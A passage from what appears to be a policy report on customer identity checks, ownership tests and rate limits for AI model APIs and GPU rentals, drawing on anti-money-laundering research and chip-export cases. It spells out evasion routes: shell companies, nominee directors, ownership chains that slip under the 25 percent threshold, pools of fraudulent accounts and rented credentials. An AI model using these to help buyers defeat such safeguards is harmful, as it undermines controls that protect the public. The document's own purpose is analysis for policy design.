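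Ansari specifies that the mechanism is "not full regulatory KYC", and the providers' current systems also fall short of that standard. AWS's identity system helps a customer control what each of its own users and programs can do. Google provides audit logs. Anthropic collects identity documents only in certain circumstances. These systems can trace a request to an account very reliably, but the account may be linked only to an email address and a card. None of them includes a search for a company's beneficial owner. Ansari adds that customer checks for training covered large buyers who committed to long jobs, whereas a model API must handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs.

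Ansari uses a grid of twelve kinds of adversary to show where each mechanism fails. The grid combines three levels of capability, from low to state-level, with four roles: the developer who trains a model, the deployer who builds a service on it, the user, and the fine-tuner who retrains it. Ansari rates each mechanism against each kind of adversary as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable.

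Authenticated accounts are adequate in two cells, partial in two, inadequate in two and not applicable in six. They work against a deployer with few resources but fail against a state-level deployer, which can run models on its own machines and never appear in the seller's logs. Rate limits do slightly better, with two cells adequate, four partial and none inadequate. Of the twenty mechanisms, thirteen are adequate against a low-capability user, six against a medium-capability one, three against a high-capability one and none against a state-level deployer.

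These readiness ratings are one author's judgements, not measurements, and they may be too high. Where companies have built the same mechanism differently, Ansari generally rates the most protective version because a regulator could require it. Until a regulator does, a buyer can go to the company with the weakest version. The ratings also don't cover open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

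### Privacy, exclusion and stolen data

An identity check links a person's legal name, and sometimes their face, to what they ask a model. The templates Anthropic may collect could count as biometric data under American state privacy laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Illinois, for example, lets people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation of its biometric law and $5,000 for each reckless one. Some users also distrust the supplier, Persona. Biometric Update notes that Founders Fund, an investment firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, has backed both Persona and Anthropic.

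Anthropic replies that it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and never to train models. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system when needed, for instance to review an appeal. This keeps the images off Anthropic's computers, but they could still leak from Persona. In October 2025, the messaging company Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' government ID photographs through an outside supplier that had used them to review appeals about users' ages. A leaked face image is harder to remedy than a leaked password or passport because the person can't replace their face.

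Exclusion is harder to measure. In October 2026, several holders of Russian passports complained that Anthropic had suspended them right after they verified their identities. One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality was the cause, and Anthropic's published rules don't ban Russian citizens. However, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban after verification. A seller that treats a passport as evidence of location will misjudge where anyone living abroad is. OpenAI accepts IDs only from the countries it supports and doesn't offer Daybreak everywhere, so some honest researchers can't apply.

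Providers can reduce these risks by collecting less data. Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, argues that third parties should receive and store as little identity data as possible. A provider could delete the images after the check and keep only the result and a scrambled version of the document number, which it would use to detect repeat use. A digital ID can reveal even less by proving a single fact, such as the holder's age, with the issuer's cryptographic signature, which is also much harder to forge than a picture of a plastic card. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse mobile driving licences and require photographs of the physical document.

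A seller that doesn't collect the images can't re-examine a disputed decision and has less evidence to give police after a crime. A signed statement that a customer is an adult also doesn't show how many accounts that person has, unless the credential can prove uniqueness too.

Another approach is to verify fewer customers. *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, from the technology research firm Forrester, likens asking a model simple questions to searching the web, which requires no identification, and reserves strong checks for risky or valuable uses. This protects most customers' privacy and limits the number of stored passports. But someone using an ordinary model for fraud will face a check only if the account looks suspicious. Forrester also expects some users who object to the checks to switch to sellers that don't ask for ID or to run models themselves, and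 people with something to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

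## Shell companies and borrowed identities

A seller checks a company by looking at its registration papers and at the person who signs for it. Both can be genuine while the real buyer stays hidden. For companies, then, the third premise depends on whether the seller can find the beneficial owner, the person behind the company.

### Standing in for someone else

In December 2009, Thai special forces seized a cargo plane in Bangkok that was carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran. Investigators traced the charter to a New Zealand company, SP Trading, and its only director, Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old who had worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. According to *Global Shell Games*, a book on untraceable companies by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, a firm that sets up companies for other people had paid her fifteen dollars each time she signed papers. She directed scores of companies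 and apparently had no idea what this one did. When the book came out in 2014, nobody had identified the people behind the shipment.

SP Trading was a shell company, a registered company with little or no business of its own. Lu was its nominee director, meaning she held the title while someone else made the decisions.

A buyer can also use a borrowed identity instead of a shell company. A real person passes the seller's check with their own document and face, then lets the buyer use the account. They may do it for money, as a favour or without understanding what they have agreed to. A better document check doesn't help, because the document is genuine and belongs to the person who presents it.

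Most subsidiaries are not hiding anyone. A lawful subsidiary usually has staff and customers, and its parent is willing to acknowledge owning it. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) point out in *Anonymous shell companies* that shell companies have honest uses too, often as holding companies. A seller that refused every company without a business of its own would turn away many legitimate investors and still miss hidden owners behind companies with real offices.

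### An ownership chain that passes the 25 percent test

Suppose a GPU rental company adopts the 25 percent ownership test that American banks use, and its customer has ten shareholders. Three firms hold 17 percent each, and seven unconnected investors hold 7 percent each. One holding company owns 60 percent of each of the three firms, and one woman owns 51 percent of the holding company.

She decides how the holding company votes, so she also decides how A, B and C vote, and together they have 51 percent of the votes in the customer. Her economic stake in it is much smaller:

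*0.51 × 0.60 × (3 × 0.17) ≈ 15.6 percent*

| Test the seller applies | Figure that matters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent, counting only direct shareholders | 17 percent | Nobody to record |
| 25 percent, multiplying the stakes along the chain | 15.6 percent | Nobody to record |
| Majority control, followed link by link | 51, 60 and 51 percent | Finds her |

Each extra layer of majority-owned firms lets the controller hold a smaller stake in the customer. With one layer between them, she always holds more than a quarter, because she owns more than half of a firm that owns more than half of the customer. With two layers her stake can be as low as just over an eighth, and with three, just over a sixteenth.

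Banks must also record a manager, but that person could be a nominee director. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have included anyone with substantial control, a description that fits the woman well. But the seller would have to learn that the holding company exists, mainly from the customer. A customer who is prepared to lie doesn't need the chain, because one nominee shareholder who holds all the shares on paper gives the seller a single owner with a real passport.

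### Thousands of emails to incorporation firms

Since 2003, the international standard has required governments to be able to trace companies to their real owners. Governments rely for this on the firms that set up companies, which are supposed to collect certified identity documents from their clients. To test whether they do, Findley and colleagues invented 21 consultants and sent 7,456 emails in their names to 3,771 of these firms in 181 countries. Each consultant said he wanted to set up a company confidentially and asked what identity documents he would have to provide.

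The team varied the rest of the email and randomly assigned a version to each firm, so they could attribute systematic differences in the replies to the wording. In the control version, the consultant came from a small, wealthy country with little corruption. In other versions, he worked in government procurement in a corruption-prone country, or came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails offered extra money or mentioned international law.

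In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) count 7,146 approaches to firms and 2,781 replies. In 616 of the replies (22 percent), the firm was willing to set up a company without any identification.

Firms in tax havens were the strictest. On average, a customer would have to approach more than 25 of them to find one that asked for no documents, compared with about ten firms in the rich OECD countries, which wrote most of the rules. Most American firms ignored the email, but 274 of the 660 that replied asked for no documents.

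The suspicious customers did about as well as the innocent ones. The terrorism profile reduced offers of untraceable companies, but it also reduced the number of firms that asked for proper documents. With the corruption profile, fewer firms replied and fewer of them complied. Findley and colleagues suspect that careful firms dropped out when the risk rose, leaving the careless ones. Citing international law made no significant difference, but telling American firms that the tax authority enforced the rules reduced violations.

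Official assessments of each country's laws were a poor guide to how firms behaved. Allred and colleagues found that the Financial Action Task Force's grade on beneficial ownership explained less than 4 percent of the variation in firms' behaviour.

A decade later, the researchers repeated the experiment with about 5,400 approaches.

| Response to the email | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
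| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for uncertified photo ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no photo ID | 8.7% | 10% |

The two samples contained different firms, so the small rise in violations may not reflect a real change. But ten years of new laws on company ownership had produced no visible improvement. For *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the researchers also formed real shell companies and asked internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. The banks barely distinguished high-risk companies from low-risk ones, if at all.

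Some of the firms that emailed offers might have asked for a passport before setting up a company, but a buyer needs only one that doesn't. If each email independently has a 10 percent chance of getting an offer, twenty emails give an 88 percent chance of at least one. A shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up. Renting one machine with eight B300 chips costs about $2,100 a day, so the company would add little to the cost of a week's computing.

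### How much criminal money the bank rules stop

Banks have applied customer checks for more than thirty years, so their record is the best available guide to what the same checks might do for computing. The best-known estimate, from Pol (2020) in *Anti-money laundering*, is that the rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures. About $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal money is intercepted each year, at a cost to businesses of more than $300 billion. Pol warns that the data are poorly validated, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

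A more basic objection is that seizures are the wrong measure of whether anti-money-laundering rules work. Moneyness' blog post *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that the rules work mainly as a tax, because criminals must pay for costly detours to avoid detection. This could be true even if the police never seized a dollar. Such a tax should make laundering more expensive over time, but *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), a long review of the research, finds no evidence that laundering has become rarer, harder or more expensive. The evidence on all three is thin, so the tax may exist but not have been measured.

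Nazzari and Reuter are more positive about investigations. They report that banks' records and reports help the police build cases against drug traffickers, people smugglers and others who launder large sums, by adding details or confirming what an informant has said. This benefit doesn't seem to grow with the number of reports. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, studied EU countries, where the number of reports per person rose by almost 240 percent on average between 2006 and 2014. Countries with more reports had more convictions, but within each country the link disappeared once they allowed for the general trend over time. One explanation is that banks report almost everything because they fear fines for reporting too little, and investigators can't find the useful reports among the rest.

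Innocent customers can lose access to services when their identities are stolen. Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes Alida, a retiree and identity theft victim whose bank closed her account after a suspicious $10,000 deposit. No other bank in Maryland would accept her as a customer, and clearing her name took sixteen months.

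### Ownership registers in 2026

A seller that doubts what a customer says about its owners is now less likely to be able to look them up in the United States. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. FinCEN exempted American companies through an interim rule in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It is also deleting the information that Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

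Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still have to report their owners to FinCEN, and that they can leave out any American owners. The law firm Butler Snow (2026) cautions that the exemption for American companies may not be final. The change has little direct effect on chip sellers, because FinCEN's database was never open to the public, but police can no longer use it to identify the person behind an American shell company named on a rental contract.

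Britain's register is public, but for years nobody checked the entries. Findley and colleagues found an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Compulsory identity checks for new directors and owners began in November 2025 and should prevent entries like that one, although Lu Zhang would have passed them. In the EU, the Court of Justice struck down general public access to the registers in 2022 on privacy grounds, but a 2024 directive restores access for people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists. A company that wants to check customers in several countries therefore faces different rules in each, and mostly gets whatever the owners chose to declare.

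### Chinese companies renting in Southeast Asia

The documented cases in computing mostly involve Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips and rented them abroad. Unlike the arms shipment, these rentals were generally legal until the November 2026 rule, and the data centres often knew whom they were serving.

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, got access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. INF was not on the US Entity List and didn't hide its name. The chief executive of Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company in the deal, said the company treats all foreign clients alike once they have met the regulations, and that INF never has physical access to the chips, the technology site Fudzilla reports. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to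 use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder. A supplier almost certainly knew about a customer that size. The November rule sets a threshold of roughly 330 B200s. INF's deal is about seven times that limit, and ByteDance's plan is more than a hundred times.

In another case, the buyer did use a front company, at the seller's request. A Chinese developer had been renting from a Malaysian data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia tightened its audits, the Malaysian operator insisted on a locally registered customer, so the developer set up a company in Kuala Lumpur with Malaysian directors and an offshore parent, according to Fudzilla. The company's purpose was to show the auditors a Malaysian customer. The arrangement apparently broke no rule on renting. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that Nvidia servers were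 not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, according to Fortune (2025).

Local directors would not satisfy the November rule, which depends on who the ultimate parent is. An operator that had asked for the front company would find it hard to deny knowing who was behind it. But an operator that had only received the Kuala Lumpur company's papers would have to trace the offshore parent, which banks and incorporation firms do badly.

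Chinese groups also bought chips outright through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that such purchases need a licence wherever the subsidiary is, and had needed one since November 2023. By May 2026, hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached Chinese-owned subsidiaries, according to industry estimates in Asia Times. The rule already covered subsidiaries based on their parent company, but an analyst cited in Tom's Hardware (2026) blames the Bureau's failure to enforce it.

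Entity List restrictions generally apply only to the listed company, not to its legally separate subsidiaries, as JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains. The US listed Inspur, a Chinese server maker, in 2023. Its American subsidiary changed its name to Aivres and kept acquiring and exporting Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia, according to the OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Federal investigations followed.

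In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its end-user controls to any company that listed companies together own at least 50 percent of, directly or indirectly. It suspended the change six weeks later. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

### Anthropic's ownership test

Anthropic added an ownership test to its terms in September 2025. The terms already excluded customers in unsupported regions such as China, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies whose owners control them from such a region, wherever the companies operate. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

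Banks ask for the name of anyone who owns at least a quarter of a company's shares, while Anthropic's test looks at which country's companies hold the majority. A Singapore firm that is 60 percent Chinese-owned fails. At 45 percent it would pass the numerical test, though Anthropic could still exclude it if it judged that the Chinese owners had control.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how it will find out who owns a customer, and Anthropic didn't ask for owners' names in the identity procedure for organisations that it had in place by August 2026. The ban probably works best on companies that don't want to lie. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that an executive still expected it to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A large company with lawyers and auditors can't easily build a business on access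 that its supplier's contract forbids. A company that is willing to lie can use a front company or a network of false API accounts like those some buyers have operated.

### From banks to chip sellers

Banking experience suggests that ownership checks on computing would deter some buyers and leave useful records, but would rarely stop a determined one. An individual with a modest budget might give up when asked for a company, a director and an explanation, but a criminal group that already launders money can reuse its shell companies and nominees. GPU sellers are unlikely to be more careful than banks, which have faced legal duties and heavy fines for decades. Even so, nearly every large bank in the US and Western Europe has paid a penalty for money-laundering violations, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025).

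Records would help investigators only if they led to the person behind the nominee. The New Zealand police had a company, a director and a signature, but could get no further. A GPU seller's records might lead further because the seller also has details that an incorporation firm lacks, such as the source of the payments and the internet addresses from which the customer connects.

Sellers have one advantage over banks when the order is large. A bank has millions of customers and can't investigate each of them, but very few companies rent 1,000 chips. A seller can visit those companies' offices, speak to their engineers and ask where their money comes from. It can also search company registers to see whether a customer's director runs scores of other firms, or whether many companies share its address, as in the small house in Cheyenne, Wyoming, where Findley and colleagues counted 2,000.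 A newly registered company with no staff or revenue would struggle to explain an order for 1,000 chips, though probably not an order for a single machine.

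## Rate limits and the problem of counting customers

A seller that can't find out who is behind a company can still limit how much the company buys. Model companies set these limits per account, so a limit works only if the buyer can't open more accounts. The limits depend on the fourth premise, that one buyer cannot appear to be several buyers.

### How model companies set limits

A rate limit on a model API usually has several parts, and a customer can be held back by any one of them. Anthropic sets separate per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. The allowance refills continuously instead of resetting each minute, so a customer with a limit of 500,000 input tokens a minute who has used them all regains about 8,300 every second. A program that asks for more than is available gets an error message and has to try again later.

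Anthropic and OpenAI also cap monthly spending. The table gives their tiers as of late November 2026. The token limits are for Claude Fable 5.2 and the model described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Tier | How a customer gets there | Monthly spending cap | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | New customers, though some begin lower | $500 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output |
| Anthropic Build | History of use, or on request | $1,000 | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output |
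| Anthropic Scale | History of use, or on request | $200,000 | 4 million input, 800,000 output |
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought in total | $500 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit bought in total | $5,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit bought in total | $200,000 | 40 million |

For a heavy user, the spending cap matters more than the limit per minute because it restricts how much work the customer can do in a month. A Start customer who runs Fable 5.2 at full speed spends $8 a minute and reaches the $500 cap in just over an hour. At the Scale tier, full speed costs $64 a minute, and the customer reaches the cap in 52 hours. *Compare models* lists OpenAI's most capable model at the same prices as Fable, so 40 million tokens a minute would cost at least $320 and exhaust the Grow cap in about ten hours.

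Anthropic doesn't count text that the model has recently processed towards the input limit, so a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80 percent of the input is reused. Coding agents reuse most of their text, so they can process several times the published limit. Customers still pay for the reused text, but at a lower price.

Both companies also restrict sudden growth. OpenAI advises customers who reach a million input tokens a minute to increase traffic by no more than 50 percent every fifteen minutes. At that pace, a customer could go from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute in about two and a half hours. This protects the servers from surges but would hardly inconvenience someone planning a week's work.

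### Rationing capacity and denying it

OpenAI says its rate limits are meant to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its machines. Its example of abuse is someone who floods the service with requests to disrupt it. The limits aren't designed to stop a customer who sends requests at a normal pace and uses the answers to do harm.

A seller can safely raise a limit that rations capacity once a customer has shown that they pay, but should raise a limit meant to deny capacity only after learning something reassuring about who the customer is or what they are doing. Published tiers mostly follow the first rule. OpenAI promotes customers automatically when their total purchases reach the next threshold, so someone who has bought $500 of credit may spend up to $200,000 a month. Anthropic also considers the account's standing, and it starts some new customers on a lower "Evaluation"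 tier, partly to prevent fraud. But its limits also rise automatically as the customer builds a history of use, so a criminal group that pays on time and avoids suspicion gets the same increases as a start-up.

Reaching the top tier has also become easier. *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, an older post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a top tier that required $1,000 in payments and a wait of at least 30 days after the first payment, with a cap of $10,000 a month. The current top tier requires $500, has a cap of $200,000 a month and lists no waiting period.

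Anthropic has also raised its limits. In September 2025, its highest published tier allowed 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). The Start tier now allows the same amount for Claude Opus 5.5. Ansari, who judges rate limiting ready to use, points out that changing a quota changes how much inference customers can run and requires no new infrastructure. That would help a regulator who wanted lower limits, but competition for customers has so far pushed the limits up.

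### The arithmetic of many accounts

A buyer with several accounts gets several allowances but has to replace the accounts that the seller closes. Two formulas describe the position:

*Total use = number of accounts × limit per account*

*Daily upkeep = number of accounts × cost of each account ÷ days each account survives*

The cost of an account includes obtaining whatever the seller asks for at sign-up, such as a phone number, payment card or identity document, and the labour of setting up the account.

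In an example where all the numbers are assumed, a buyer holds 20,000 accounts that cost $50 each and last ten days on average. The number of accounts is realistic, since Anthropic has described a single network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The buyer has to replace 2,000 accounts a day, which costs $100,000. If each account can use $20 of tokens a day, the buyer gets $400,000 worth daily, roughly what 560 rented chips would produce at Fable 5.2 prices. Replacing accounts therefore adds 25 cents to every dollar of tokens.

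The next table keeps the buyer's target at $400,000 of tokens a day and changes what the seller does.

| Case | Accounts needed | Cost of each | Days each survives | Upkeep per day | Added to each $1 of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | $50 | 10 | $100,000 | $0.25 |
| Dearer accounts | 20,000 | $200 | 10 | $400,000 | $1.00 |
| Shorter survival | 20,000 | $50 | 2 | $500,000 | $1.25 |
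| Limit of $5 a day | 80,000 | $50 | 10 | $400,000 | $1.00 |
| All three changes | 80,000 | $200 | 2 | $8,000,000 | $20.00 |

The effects of the three changes multiply. Each change alone makes tokens at most about twice as expensive as they are for an honest customer, which a well-funded company might accept. Together, the changes make tokens 21 times as expensive, and almost any buyer would do better to rent chips and run an open-weight model.

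Shorter account survival also changes how an attacker's costs grow over time. In *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, which analyses the cost of posing as many participants in open networks such as Bitcoin, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) distinguish resources that an attacker buys once and reuses indefinitely, such as mining hardware, from those the attacker must pay for again in every period. Only the second kind makes the cost grow in proportion to both the number of identities and the time. An account that is never closed is the first kind, because the buyer pays $50 once and can use it for years, but regular bans force the buyer to keep paying for replacements.

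At the limits companies actually publish, however, the buyer needs far fewer accounts. A budget of $400,000 a day is $12 million a month, which sixty accounts capped at $200,000 each can cover. If these accounts also cost $50 each and last ten days, replacing them costs $300 a day. Sixty accounts that each spend $6,700 a day would probably attract more attention from the seller than thousands of small ones, but many legitimate companies spend that much. The fourth premise therefore fails for anyone who can open a few dozen accounts and get them promoted.

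A waiting period would help here, with little inconvenience to most honest customers. If accounts last ten days on average and the risk of losing one is the same every day, only about 5 percent last thirty days. Under OpenAI's old rule, a buyer would have needed to open about twenty accounts for each one that reached the top tier.

Lower limits harm ordinary users more. Five dollars buys 125,000 output tokens from Fable 5.2 if none of it is spent on input. An engineer with a budget of $300 a day, which Apple reportedly allows some of its staff, would reach a $5 limit in eight minutes if they spent the budget evenly over an eight-hour day. A small company whose product depends on the model would have to turn its own customers away. The seller could lift the limit for anyone who verifies their identity or signs a contract, and many customers would accept that. The low limit would then mainly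 affect people who can't or won't identify themselves, some of whom have good reasons.

### How sellers link accounts

A seller can also try to work out which accounts belong to the same buyer by looking for things the accounts share, though most of these also have innocent explanations.

| Signal | What suggests a single buyer | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Many accounts use one card or cryptocurrency wallet | An employer pays for its staff |
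| Network | Many accounts connect from one internet address | A university, office or mobile network shares it |
| Timing | Accounts open together, or one starts as another stops | Term begins, or a shift changes |
| Requests | The same long instructions appear in many accounts | Customers use the same popular program |

Model API sellers can use all four signals, except where they have agreed not to keep a customer's text. Companies that rent out chips generally have only the first three, because they don't see what their customers run.

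A seller can link any two accounts that share a card, an address or an unusual set of instructions. When one account breaks the rules, the seller can follow these links to examine every connected account and close many of them.

Closing linked accounts together greatly increases the buyer's costs. Suppose each of the 20,000 accounts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being detected each day. If nothing connects the accounts, they last 1,000 days on average, and replacing them at $50 each costs $1,000 a day. Now suppose they come in groups of 100 that share a payment card, and the seller closes the whole group when it detects one member. The chance that at least one of the 100 is detected on a given day is about 9.5 percent, so a group lasts about ten and a half days on average. Replacing the accounts then costs about $95,000 a day, even though the seller is no better at detecting a single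 bad account.

A careful buyer can use a separate card and connection for each account, but this makes each account more expensive. The requests are harder to disguise, because the buyer usually wants all the accounts to work on the same job. Varying the instructions takes effort and may make the results less consistent.

The same method can hurt groups of honest customers. Suppose 200 students on a course open accounts in the first week of term, connect through the university's network and run the same starter program from their lecturer. Their accounts match on network, timing and requests, and only their payment details show that they are different people. In *Clear Human Web*, a proposal for proving to websites that a person is behind each visit, Porcelli (2026) notes that websites most often challenge people who share an internet address. Users of Tor, a network that hides people's addresses,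 fare worst.

Even a small error rate affects many people when a seller closes accounts in groups. If a million honest customers fall into groups of 100 and the seller mistakes one group in a thousand for a single buyer, it closes 1,000 honest accounts.

A seller could instead put linked accounts under one shared limit. A single buyer would then lose the advantage of having many accounts, while 200 students would have to work more slowly, but their university could explain the situation before anyone lost an account. A university can also avoid the problem by opening one account for everybody, since Anthropic and OpenAI both set limits per organisation, but it then has to divide the allowance itself. OpenAI advises customers who pass its models on to others to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, and to consider a manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

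### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

A credential could directly establish that the person opening an account doesn't already have one, instead of leaving the provider to guess by linking accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The issuer, which might be a government, must give each eligible person at most one credential. The holder must appear at each service under a separate pseudonym that nobody can connect with the holder's pseudonyms elsewhere, even if the services and the issuer work together.

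In a typical design, the holder's phone produces the pseudonym by combining a secret in the credential with the name of the service. The same service always receives the same pseudonym, so it can detect when someone signs up twice, while other services receive pseudonyms that look unrelated. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. Adler and colleagues rely on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

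Later work has addressed some of the engineering. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal basis for such credentials, which can also prove attributes like the holder's age or institution. *STAR* (2026) describes an anonymous rate limiter that uses trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read.

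Porcelli's proposal builds on the digital identity wallets that EU member states must offer by December 2026. A person shows their state identity credential to an issuer once per period and receives a fixed number of tokens, which here means digital tickets and not pieces of text. The issuer signs the tickets without seeing them, so it can't recognise them when the person uses them later. The number of visitors that one person can appear as on a site in one period is then at most

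*k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ*

where each *k* is the number of tickets that one of the site's accepted issuers gives a person. If a seller accepts three issuers and each gives one ticket, a person can appear as three customers. An issuer that is careless or dishonest breaks the limit at every site that accepts it.

Current wallets can't enforce even this limit. The issuer counts tickets against a pseudonym that the wallet generates, but the present design lets a user hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer and delete old ones. Someone who wants more tickets can therefore present the same identity again under a new pseudonym. The EU's technical framework includes a stricter pseudonym as a long-term requirement, but no wallet offers it yet.

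With a working credential, a buyer who wanted 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people, and a person whose account the seller closed couldn't open another under the same pseudonym. If accounts still lasted ten days, the buyer would need 2,000 new people every day, or 730,000 in a year. This depends on each person having a permanent pseudonym. Porcelli's tickets don't carry one, so a seller using them couldn't recognise someone it had banned, and that person could return with new tickets in the next period.

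But credentials that prove each customer is a unique person are less useful for companies, which account for much of the demand for tokens. A firm with 500 employees may need one account with a very high limit, and the seller can't work out that limit from proof that the founder is a unique person. Even if each person could open only one company account, a buyer would need only sixty willing people to reach $400,000 a day at the published caps. The credentials are most useful for small personal accounts, where the seller can set one modest limit for everybody.

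### Renting out a credential

People can also sell the use of a credential. This happened in Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in August 2019 that gave each verified person one identity. Members proved that they were separate people by taking tests at the same time. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that hidden pools of accounts soon formed anyway. "Puppeteers" controlled most of the pools and, at best, paid members to prove their uniqueness periodically. They also found that three entities came to control about 19 percent of the accounts and 24 percent of the rewards. Idena kept out bots, but its tests couldn't show whether people were acting for themselves.

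A market for borrowed identities already exists in other settings. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of an online marketplace, describes an advertisement offering $60 an hour for a native English speaker to take someone else's place in job interviews and daily team communications. The work was estimated at 30 hours, for a total of $1,800. A related advertisement from the same source drew 72 applications. Lending a credential to open an account would take much less work, so people might do it for far less money.

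Porcelli argues that renting out credentials is at least self-limiting, because people can sell only the allowance they would otherwise use. With one account per person, the person who rents out a credential and the person who uses it can't both be customers of the same seller. This discourages people who use AI models every day, but someone who never uses them gives up nothing by renting. Issuers can make credentials expire and ask holders to verify themselves again, but Idena's pools paid their members to do so. Maleki and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about quotas per person, which work only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credentials behind them.

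Renting credentials is likely to be a serious weakness when the buyer is a company that can recruit abroad, and a smaller one when the buyer is an individual who would have to find and trust hundreds of strangers. Anyone who rents out a credential could also report the buyer.

### Limits pooled across sellers

A buyer can also stay under each seller's limit by splitting its purchases among several sellers. A pooled limit would cap each customer's total use across all the sellers.

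This conflicts with the privacy that uniqueness credentials provide. Because each seller sees a different pseudonym, nobody can tell that a customer of one is also a customer of another. Porcelli accepts this limitation to make visits impossible to link. In principle, an issuer could give each person a single stock of tickets for use at all sellers, and the sellers could share a list of spent tickets. That would limit each person's total without revealing who spent what. In Porcelli's scheme, though, sites don't share such a list, so a dishonest user can spend the same ticket once at every site.

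Pooling by name is simpler but requires sellers to exchange customer records. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists coordination between cloud providers and privacy requirements in law and contracts among the unsolved problems of monitoring at the cloud level. Sellers would also need a common unit, since some sell tokens and others sell chip-hours, and they would have to count purchases of the same model through different channels. Anthropic, for instance, also sells Claude through AWS, where customers begin at the Start tier and move up as they pay their AWS invoices.

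Pooling helps only modestly unless sellers can already count their own customers. Splitting purchases among ten sellers multiplies a customer's allowance by ten, but using 20,000 accounts multiplies it by 20,000, and a pooled system would record those accounts as 20,000 different people. Pooling works best against a customer with one well-documented identity, such as a large company that buys from several suppliers under its own name.

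Sellers could share less information and still make it harder to buy through many accounts. They could exchange only the payment details and document numbers behind accounts closed for serious abuse. A card or passport rejected by one seller would then be rejected by all of them, and the buyer would have to replace it before buying from any of them again. An honest customer whom one seller had banned by mistake would face the same block and have nowhere else to buy while the appeal was pending.

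## Resellers and stolen keys

Identity checks and rate limits both apply to the account holder. The fifth premise is that the account holder is the one using the capacity. This is false whenever the user gets access through an intermediary, which happens every day, sometimes lawfully and sometimes not.

### Four kinds of middleman

| Middleman | Whom the original seller has checked | Who could identify the real user |
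|---|---|---|
| Authorised reseller, such as a cloud company | The reseller | The reseller, where the user has an account |
| Routing service | The routing service | The routing service, if it asks |
| Gray-market reseller | An invented or borrowed customer, or a real one who is breaking the contract | Perhaps the reseller, who has good reason not to |
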